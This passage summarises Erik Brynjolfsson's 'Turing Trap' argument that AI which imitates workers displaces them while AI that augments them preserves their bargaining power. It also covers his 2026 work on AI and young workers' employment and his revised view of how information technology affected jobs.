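*The Turing Trap* (2022) sets out the new position. The title refers to Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if its conversation could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks imitation is the wrong goal. He asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. Nobody would have had to work, but people would still have lived with Greek medicine and transport. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing things nobody could do before.

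Machines that imitate workers replace them, which lowers wages and shifts power to the machines' owners. When machines extend what people can do, workers are still needed and can bargain for a share of the gain. Brynjolfsson argues that engineers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to choose machines that imitate people. The United States, for instance, taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. In 2011 he and McAfee had presented racing with machines mainly as advice to workers and entrepreneurs, but by 2022 he was describing it as a choice for the people who design, buy and tax the technology.

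The payroll study applies that distinction by separating occupations that hand tasks over to AI from those that work alongside it. In June 2026, a Fortune article by Lichtenberg (2026), *‘It’s not going away’*, credited Brynjolfsson with calling the "AI entry-level jobs crisis" early. Two months later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) were more careful, writing in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, that they could not yet say definitively whether AI had caused the gap or whether it would grow.

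His position has changed most on the older question of how information technology affects employment. In 2011 he co-wrote a book about why it might not lead to strong growth in jobs and wages. The August 2026 paper says the information technology revolution "ultimately led to robust growth in employment and real wages" once workers and firms had adjusted.
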